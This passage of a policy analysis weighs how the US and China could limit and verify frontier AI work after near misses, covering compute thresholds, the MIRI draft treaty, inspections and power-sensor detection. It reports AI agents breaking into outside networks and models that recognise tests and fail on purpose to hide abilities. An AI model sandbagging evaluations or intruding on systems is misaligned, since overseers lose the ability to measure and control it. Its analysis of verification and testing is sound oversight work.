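Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese minister could say the same about the Americans. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement under which both stop.

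### How a compute threshold works

Most existing compute thresholds require developers to report training runs above the threshold, assess their risks or accept closer scrutiny, but do not ban the runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a proxy for capability, and that the burden is small because only a few companies train frontier models, once or twice a year. An emergency agreement could use the same measure to prohibit runs above a threshold.

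A regulator can estimate the compute before training starts, from two numbers in the developer's plan:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the ones it uses count.

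Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The run needs

6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The regulator can make a second estimate from the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. At 40 percent of that speed, it performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A thousand such chips perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes

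10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. In the same 29 days, 100,000 chips can complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

On these figures, the 100,000 chips would pass a low limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours, perhaps before anyone outside the data centre noticed that a run had begun.

Proposals use both the speed of the chips, measured in operations per second (FLOPS), and the size of the training run, measured in total operations (FLOP). The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are so similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a pause, mentions 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS as a possible limit on the capacity of a group of chips and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a possible limit on a training run.

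### What the threshold misses

Better algorithms can make a threshold out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability requires 1,000 chips for 29 days today, 16 chips could produce it in the same time after a little less than four years at the slower rate, or about one year at the faster rate. A government can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but it would eventually have to monitor groups of chips too small to find.

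Reinforcement learning often comes after the initial training that the formula describes. The model makes many attempts at each task, and whether the operations in those attempts count depends on how the rule defines training. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this kind of training also needs fewer updates between devices, so it is easier to spread across several sites. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute of the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

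A developer can also use more compute after training has finished, by letting the model work on a problem for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any duty to this inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a measure that includes both:

*a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute).

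If the weights *a* and *b* were equal, a developer who trained a model with a tenth of the compute could make up for it by using ten times as much on each problem. The paper calls the measure imperfect. Negotiators would also struggle to agree on the weights, because extra thinking time helps much more with some tasks than with others.

A threshold on training compute cannot recall models that have already been released, and copying them requires no training. By mid-2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had published the weights of many of them.

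*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She is probably right about thresholds that have to last for years, but an emergency agreement might need one for only three months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about a quarter at the slower rate, which a cautious threshold could allow for. At the faster rate, it would fall by almost two-thirds, and the governments would have to revise the threshold during the agreement.

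### Keeping people in charge of major attacks

The military ban could take effect at once because both governments have already accepted the principle of human control. They accepted it in 2024 for nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, in November 2026 for major military action. An emergency agreement could add the missing definitions of major military action and sufficient human involvement.

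The agreement would be clearer if it listed the few actions that need human approval rather than describing them in a general phrase. The list could include launching nuclear weapons, attacking the other side's nuclear forces or command systems, and using force first against its territory. Automatic defences against incoming missiles would need an exemption, because a person often cannot react in time. The officer should see the sensor data behind a recommendation and have time to refuse it, so that approval is more than a formality.

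Without such a list, a commander could divide a large attack into many small ones that each seem minor. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officers from both countries could write some together. They would learn which decisions the ban most needs to cover without having to reveal how their own systems work.

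### The far end of the range

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. Its limits depend on the size of the training run.

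| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval in advance and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would give the agreement's technical body its code, data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause. It could also exempt safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, unless either country vetoed it.

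The prohibition starts below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MIRI chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because it wanted some margin for better algorithms. The head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

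The separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP restricts how much more a developer can train a frontier model that predates the agreement. It would cover any further training, whatever the developer called it. A developer might still split the work into several smaller runs, so the rule would need to add up all the training that a model and its descendants receive.

The draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. Officials would classify each activity as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. A state could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

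MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but proposes it because a compute limit alone would lose its effect as algorithms improved, sometimes in sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft is a poor fit for the 2026 incidents because it would stop new frontier training but let companies keep running existing models, and an existing model powered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. MIRI acknowledges that controls on inference would be more invasive. In August 2025 it thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That assumption looks weaker now that a leading laboratory says its models are helping to build their successors.

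MIRI also admits that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and Trump's remarks against "globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit confirm this. The draft is still useful in an emergency because negotiators could take individual clauses from it, such as the limit on further training, without accepting the rest.

### A narrower agenda of shared testing

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes much less. He wants the United States and China to discuss how to test models for the most extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before its release. He rejects a grand bargain to end their AI competition, which he considers neither realistic nor desirable, and any deal that would trade American chips for Chinese safety promises.

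Such talks failed in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese side mostly wanted to discuss export controls. Singer thinks they could go better now. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. If laboratories in both countries measure the same danger in roughly the same way, each government has more reason to believe the other's warnings.

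He also says neither side should explain how it tries to make models reveal sensitive data, or hand over specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone build a weapon. That leaves testing methods, which companies would help both governments discuss without giving away trade secrets.

Shared testing, which was also among Bessent's aims for the Shenzhen talks, is cheap and could begin within weeks, but it doesn't restrict anything, because the two governments could still do nothing when a model fails. The Center for American Progress proposes that they also define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige both to slow down. A narrow definition based on particular test results would be easier to apply than a general one, and it would meet CCTV's condition about separating security from competition.

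### Which limit suits which near miss?

The choice of limits should depend on what went wrong. The table below suggests which limits to impose first after each of the four kinds of AI near miss, and which would help little. These suggestions are judgments.

| Near miss | Limits to impose first | Limits that would help little |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into an outside network | Suspend that kind of agent and close outside connections in training and testing | Compute threshold, military ban |
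| AI helps people prepare an attack | Restrict the release of models with the same ability | Training without internet access |
| A military system almost causes escalation | Suspend that system and require a human decision | Release restriction, compute threshold |
| A laboratory test gives an alarming result | Hold back the model and stop its training | Military ban |

The right response to misuse depends on how the plotters got the model. If they used a company's service, the company can close their accounts and strengthen its safeguards for other users. If they downloaded the weights, it is too late to restrict that model's release, and a restriction can only stop the release of later models. The governments would then do better to protect the targets, for example by tightening security at biological laboratories, which Singer notes would have to happen worldwide.

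A military near miss may involve software much smaller than a frontier model. A program that mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile might have taken far less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, and even the MIRI draft would not restrict a training run that small.

The case for a compute threshold is strongest after an alarming laboratory result. If a new model was dangerous in ways that nobody had predicted, both governments would have reason to stop larger training runs until they understood why. Banning only that model would not prevent a competitor from reaching the same ability a few months later. If the result instead showed that the model could carry out AI research by itself, the limit on automated research would address the danger more directly, though the governments would need longer to write it.

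### Can a test result trigger a limit?

The governments could agree to restrict a model once it shows a particular ability, rather than once it reaches a certain size. This would target the danger directly and leave harmless large models unrestricted. MIRI would prefer this approach in principle but chose limits based on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. An emergency agreement could still use ability-based limits during and after training.

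A trigger has to describe a specific task, such as breaking into a copy of a well-defended network without human help. The agreement should also specify how much inference compute the agent may use, because a model that fails in an hour may succeed if it runs for a week.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested. A model might then behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability by failing on purpose. This affects tests of behaviour most, such as whether an agent will leave its test environment when it gets the chance. Tests of ability are more reliable because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. A developer could also cheat by training a model to fail.

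Recognition makes a clean result much less reassuring. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that their test detects the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 percent.

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability. The test then detects only 45 percent of them, and after a clean result the chance is still

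(0.3 × 0.55) ÷ (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7) ≈ 19 percent.

If a model breaks into the copied network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew about the test. Officials can therefore impose a limit based on a bad result, but a single clean result should not be enough to lift one, because the model may be hiding an ability. Before lifting a limit, officials could ask the developer to train the model briefly on the dangerous task, which often reveals hidden abilities. They could also study how the model behaves in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

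A government that wanted to avoid a limit could test less, so the agreement should require tests at fixed points, such as before a release and before an agent gets access to outside systems. The parties would use compute to help decide which models need testing. *Beyond Training* reports that even researchers who favour compute thresholds accept that these need to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

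Real incidents should also trigger the suspension. OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face and the Australian government, which is better evidence of what they can do than any laboratory test. If an agent breaks into an outside network, the suspension should begin at once, without waiting for a test to confirm the capability.

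## How could compliance be verified within days, weeks and months?

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign network and Washington orders American companies to suspend all such systems. Beijing would want to know whether the companies had obeyed. Within days it could see from space whether a large data centre had shut down. Within weeks its inspectors could count the chips inside, if Washington let them in. Finding out what running chips are computing would take months at best, and most of the equipment that could do this without exposing company secrets does not exist yet.

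Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each verification method would take to design and put in place. Their shortest category is "under a year", so dividing it into days and weeks requires judging which methods need no new equipment. The estimates assume enormous political will, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but on a global scale. The methods would take longer to put in place with less political will.

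### Four checks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. A government has to confirm that its rival's reports of AI work are accurate, that the reported work follows the rules, that the reported data centres are doing no other work, and that there are no unreported data centres. A rival that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so strong evidence on three cannot make up for weak evidence on the fourth.

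They also describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle perform all four checks. The table gives times for the closest matching methods in Scher and Thiergart.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues | Time, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing | 2–4 years for checks on a chip's location |
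| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the operator's reports | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware | 2–5 years for secure devices beside chips |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run samples of the work | Could fit existing chips; unsolved technical problems | Under 2 years for power recordings; 1–5 years for re-running work |
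| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations under legal protection | Ready to use; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents; results depend on how well people lie | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies, intercepts and computer operations | Has precedents and may need no cooperation; results uncertain | Under 1 year for satellites and for tracking key experts |

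Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that a determined state could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An emergency agreement would therefore have to start with the layers based on people, along with satellite images. Baker and colleagues count the images only as a supplement to the six layers because they are less reliable.

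### The first days

The quickest evidence is a public order in which each government names the companies, the systems they must suspend and the time the order takes effect. This proves only that the government gave an instruction. But because the order is public, thousands of employees, customers and suppliers would know the rule, and any of them could recognise a breach.

Satellites can then show whether a large site is running. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. They cite an experimental program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample from satellite images, but missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this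 single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. This matters less in the first days because some of the most important sites are already public knowledge. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify ones that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

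A complete shutdown is the easiest measure to verify. The operator disconnects the site from the grid and its backup generators, and a site with 100,000 H100s stops drawing about 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming this from electricity records, knowledge of the generators on site and possibly thermal images. The electricity records would have to come from utilities in the country under suspicion, but a foreign satellite can take thermal images without permission.

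The drawback is that a full shutdown cuts off every customer of the AI company, along with any unrelated services that share the building. A government would probably prefer to stop only the training and let the company keep serving customers. But then the site would stay warm, and satellite images could not show whether the training had stopped.

Intelligence agencies could help fill that gap with intercepted messages or informants. This evidence is more useful for exposing a violation than for proving there was none. A government may also be unable to share its evidence without revealing how it got it, which makes an accusation easy to deny.

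### Counting, sealing and asking

In the following weeks, the two governments could exchange lists of their AI data centres and the number and type of chips in each. Baker and colleagues consider such lists less sensitive than records of what the chips do, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. China might still hesitate, because an accurate list could reveal how many chips its companies had obtained despite American export controls. A promise not to punish past purchases would make an accurate list more likely.

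Inspectors would then visit the sites and compare the chips' identification numbers with the list. They would not need to check every chip. If 2 percent of the listed chips are missing and the inspectors check 150 places on the list at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95 percent.

Inspectors would need to check practically the same number of chips whether the site holds 10,000 or 100,000, so a small team could inspect a very large data centre. One missing chip could be an honest mistake, such as a chip sent for repair, but several would be a reason to ask where they went.

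A count is valid only for the day of the visit, so inspectors need a way to detect later changes. If a rack of chips is switched off, they can put a numbered seal on its power connection and check it when they return. Cameras can watch racks that are still running, and guards from both countries can watch what goes in and out of the building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that joint monitoring of entrances would take less than two years to set up, and cite the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. They estimate one to five years for tamper-evident protection of the chips themselves. In the first weeks, inspectors would have to rely on ordinary seals and cameras.

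Staff interviews can reveal things that leave no trace in the hardware, such as whether a team has renamed a forbidden project. Inspectors would ask engineers, managers and technicians the same questions separately and look for inconsistencies. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding the interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. They also suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chip production, since a secret project would need some of them.

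Informants need more protection than interviewees because they come forward on their own. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run could face prosecution for espionage in either country. Both governments would have to exempt such reports from their secrecy laws, and Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum as well. Informants are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each of 500 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report would be above 99 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent.

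### Slowing the data between chips

Limits on the connections between chips might be available earlier than other technical limits. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange the corrections they calculate for the model's weights, whereas chips answering customers' questions mostly send and receive short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think operators could do this in less than a year with modified networking equipment, and inspectors could check it with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

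A full set of corrections for a model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A group limited to sending 20 megabytes a second would need 4,000 seconds, or more than an hour, for one exchange. A training run with 10,000 such exchanges would spend roughly 15 months on them.

But engineers have found ways to train with far fewer exchanges. If the chips exchanged corrections a hundredth as often, the same run would spend less than five days on them. The limit would then achieve little unless governments made it much stricter, which would interfere with services that handle images or video. Scher and Thiergart concede both weaknesses but still consider the limit one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon.

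### Equipment that is still in development

Power sensors have made the most visible progress in 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current's patterns during permitted work (answering requests or standing idle) and raised an alarm whenever the current deviated from those patterns. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

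This is a good result for one chip and a small model, but a data centre operates at a far larger scale. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as chips in a large training run would. Nobody has tested this approach yet, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

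The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits a permitted task, constant alarms will show inspectors that something is wrong. However, if the operator included forbidden training in the recording, the monitor may not raise an alarm when that training is run again. Inspectors can check for this by running some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every case. To rule it out, they would have to control what ran on the chips during the recording, which requires at least temporary access to the code.

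In two other tests in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, programs learned from labelled examples to recognise training. According to Kimpson, the programs were 97 and 98 percent accurate in ordinary conditions. The detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's program fell to 43 percent against one disguise that was not in its examples.

Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of everything that passes through. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, to find out whether it fitted the reported work.

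Optical splitters would let the operator see every signal that the device sends to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, provided that guards also prevented anyone from carrying it out on a disk, but it would not stop the training itself.

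Chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. Nvidia and Huawei have each introduced or announced a feature called Confidential Computing, which can run an agreed program on secret data and release only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used such features for confidential safety tests with Anthropic. This could help verify a release restriction, since a foreign government could test a model without getting its weights. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. China would also have little reason to trust a security feature from an American chip designer.

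A separate secure processor beside each chip might ease that problem. Both would sit in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, though they gave two to five years for such devices in general. An emergency agreement could pay for this work but could not rely on the result.

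### Rechecking a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a company's reports by repeating some of the work. The company keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. The inspectors choose segments of the run at random. For each segment, they start from the saved copy at its beginning, repeat the computation on trusted computers and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take one to five years to get ready, mainly because both governments would need a data centre that neither suspects of leaking secrets.

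Suppose that the inspectors recheck 1 percent of the segments and that 300 segments break the rule. Each of those has a 99 percent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent.

Whether 300 is realistic depends on the size of a segment and of the violation. If a segment is one hour's work by 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, it contains about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. For segments of that size, the chances are:

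| Forbidden training | Segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 694 | 99.9 percent |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 69 | 50 percent |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 7 | 7 percent |

If inspectors rechecked 1 percent of these segments, they would almost certainly catch a new training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but they would miss further training at its 10<sup>23</sup> limit about half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the smaller violation, they would have to recheck more than 4 percent.

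The calculation assumes that the company cannot predict which segments the inspectors will choose and that every recheck of a forbidden segment exposes the violation. If only half of those rechecks exposed the violation, the chance of detection with 300 forbidden segments would fall from 95 to 78 percent. Repeating a computation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same numbers, so the inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a company might try to hide changes among them.

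Inspectors also need to know that the reported work accounts for all the time the chips were running. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, less than 1 percent of that total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's chip-hours. Honest records are rarely that exact. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run reported as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

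A higher threshold is much easier to verify. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy the same site for almost the whole month, and to hide it the company would have to falsely explain nearly everything its chips did. If an agreement has to begin quickly, a threshold that inspectors can check may be worth more than the safety margin of a lower one.

### Sites that nobody declared

The sampling calculation applies only to data centres on the list. Inspectors could recheck every declared segment and still have no chance of finding an unlisted data centre, because its work is never sampled.

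Investigators could use chip production records to look for undeclared sites. They would start with the number of chips factories had made, trace them through packaging and sale, and subtract those that inspectors had counted or owners had scrapped. The remaining chips would be unaccounted for. This is feasible because the industry is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

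Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. That remainder sets a rough but very high upper limit on the size of a secret data centre. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s for a month, a thousandth of the remainder. Even if investigators traced 99.9 percent of all the chips, about 20,000 would still be untraced. If these were as fast as H100s, they could do 20 such runs at once.

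Sales records also name a chip's owner rather than the building it is in. TSMC's records would not cover chips made in Chinese factories, so the United States would depend on Chinese records and its own intelligence for those. The method works best for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain practical for some years because a factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

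Existing sites get harder to find as they get smaller. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the installation fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is actively hiding its sites, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

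A secret project could also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. This is why they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

The MIRI draft would combine supply-chain tracking with compulsory reporting, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that one side finds suspicious. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors who found a hidden cluster would then not have to prove what it had been computing, because its existence would be a violation. An emergency agreement could adopt the same rule with a much higher limit, such as 5,000 H100-equivalents, so that universities and small companies would not have to register.

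### Which limits can be checked early?

These methods suit some of the possible limits much better than others. The table entries are judgments about the first month or two.

| Limit | Best early evidence | What could easily escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of large data centres | Heat and electricity use | Small or hidden sites |
| Suspension of one kind of agent | Staff interviews and company logs | A copy of the model on other computers |
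| Release restriction | Tests of public products and searches for published weights | Private sales and use inside a government |
| Training without internet access | Inspection of a site's outside connections | Training at another site |
| Limit on automated AI research | Interviews and records of who approved each experiment | Research recorded as ordinary programming |
| Compute threshold | Chip counts and slower connections between chips | Several small sites working together |
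| Military ban | Informants and intelligence | Almost everything |

A halt at large data centres is easy to check because it changes something physical, but a ban on one kind of training changes only the software, so the building looks and sounds the same. Chip counts are nearly useless for verifying the suspension of an agent, since a company could run it on a few of its declared chips. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They think only network taps and security features in chips might eventually detect violations on a much smaller scale.

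A ban on publishing a model's weights is easier to verify than the other software rules, because anyone can search the internet for the files. A restriction on selling access is harder to test, because a dishonest company could recognise the foreign government's test accounts and give them a safer model.

The promise of human control over major attacks is the hardest to verify, because neither military would let foreign inspectors into its command posts. The two governments could exchange descriptions of their approval procedures, but these would show how the system is supposed to work rather than how officers use it.

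### What inspectors must not see

Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too much applies strongly to AI, because the most valuable secrets are easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 40-billion-parameter model fit on an ordinary memory stick. An inspector who reads the code to confirm that it is harmless could also learn the methods that made the model good. Scher and Thiergart warn that in an international AI race, a government might guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

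An emergency agreement should begin with evidence that requires no access to code. Chip counts, seals and measurements of heat or power reveal roughly how much computing a country has, but not how its models work. Inspectors could count the equipment without examining it closely, as the Americans did with the Soviet missiles in 1962.

Later checks could use a shared computer. The company loads its records, the inspectors load their test, and the machine outputs only "pass" or "fail". Both sides have to believe that the machine does nothing else, and Scher and Thiergart call shared computing facilities of this kind a tall order. Until someone builds one, inspectors who need to read code could live at the site and have only limited contact with their own government. This would protect secrets reasonably well against careless leaks, but less well against a trained spy with a good memory.

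Military data centres need a different solution. Inspectors who entered them might learn about weapons or intelligence work unrelated to the agreement. But if the agreement exempted these sites completely, either country could move forbidden training there. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. This is sensible for new data centres but would not help in the first month.

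The two governments could instead let each side keep a fixed number of uninspected chips, too few to complete a forbidden run before the agreement ends. At a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 30,000 uninspected H100s would need about 97 days, so each military could keep that many during a 90-day agreement. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, each could keep only 300, which neither is likely to accept. The allowance would also have to include any chips each side might have hidden, and nobody knows how many those are.

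### What the first 30 days could establish

A realistic package would start on the first day with public orders and the shutdown of the systems involved in the incident. By about the tenth day, the governments could exchange lists of their largest AI data centres, perhaps 20 on each side. In the remaining time, inspectors could visit a few of these centres, check a sample of the chips, seal the racks that are supposed to be off, install cameras and interview staff.

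Inspecting three or four sites in each country would be a good result for the first month. The 1962 inspections took ten days to arrange, even though they took place on the open sea. The American government would need consent from the private companies that own the country's data centres, unless it had the legal power to let foreigners in. China would have to admit American officials to buildings it may consider strategic.

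If all went well, the two governments could then say that the orders were in force, that the named sites had shut down or disconnected the relevant equipment, that the seals were intact, and that the chips at the visited sites matched the lists to within about 2 percent. They could also say that neither had found an undeclared site above 10 megawatts, as long as they admitted that a well-hidden one might exist.

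The inspectors could not confirm that all dangerous training had stopped, that the chips still running were only serving customers, that no copy of the suspended model was running elsewhere, or that either country's armed forces were complying. Officials would do better to publish the list of sites and what the inspectors had checked at each than to announce that compliance was "verified". The findings about those sites could still be true if a hidden training run were discovered later.

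## What would keep the agreement in force, and for how long?

After the first month of inspections, the two governments could know that a few named sites had obeyed their orders. They would still have to decide how long the restrictions should last and what to do if one side broke them. The 1972 US–Soviet freeze on missile launchers and the 2013 Joint Plan of Action with Iran, both interim agreements, are useful models. Neither followed a near miss, so they are evidence of how governments keep a temporary freeze going, but not of how quickly a near miss can lead to one.

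### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

The Interim Agreement broadly froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years, from October 1972 to October 1977. It was "essentially a holding action", according to the American government's account reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). Both sides promised to keep negotiating a fuller treaty and agreed that the temporary terms would not prejudice the later ones. This made it easier for each side to accept a balance it might have refused in a permanent treaty. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, while the United States kept its lead in missiles with several warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

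Each side checked the other by national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk.

The two governments took disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), negotiators suggested such a permanent body in 1969, before they had agreed on any limits, because they expected problems to arise. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* reports that military officers, diplomats, scientists and intelligence experts from both countries met there twice a year.

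The commission worked partly because it met in private. At a US Senate hearing in 1979, Ambassador Robert Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any accusation in a confidential meeting, even of "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public. They also admitted falling behind in dismantling some weapons. The Soviet side complained about 177 old American launchers, which Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, thought was partly to balance the American complaints. The United States responded with details of which launchers it had sold, and with photographs.

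The hardest dispute concerned the Soviet SS-19 missile. During the negotiations, the United States had wanted to classify any missile much larger than the Soviet SS-11 as "heavy", which would have stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with bigger ones. The Soviet side refused, so the United States announced its definition unilaterally. In April 1973 the Soviet Union tested the SS-19, which was too big to count as light under the American definition. The United States did not raise the matter in the commission until early 1975, because its analysts had needed time to measure the missile and its officials had disagreed about how to respond.

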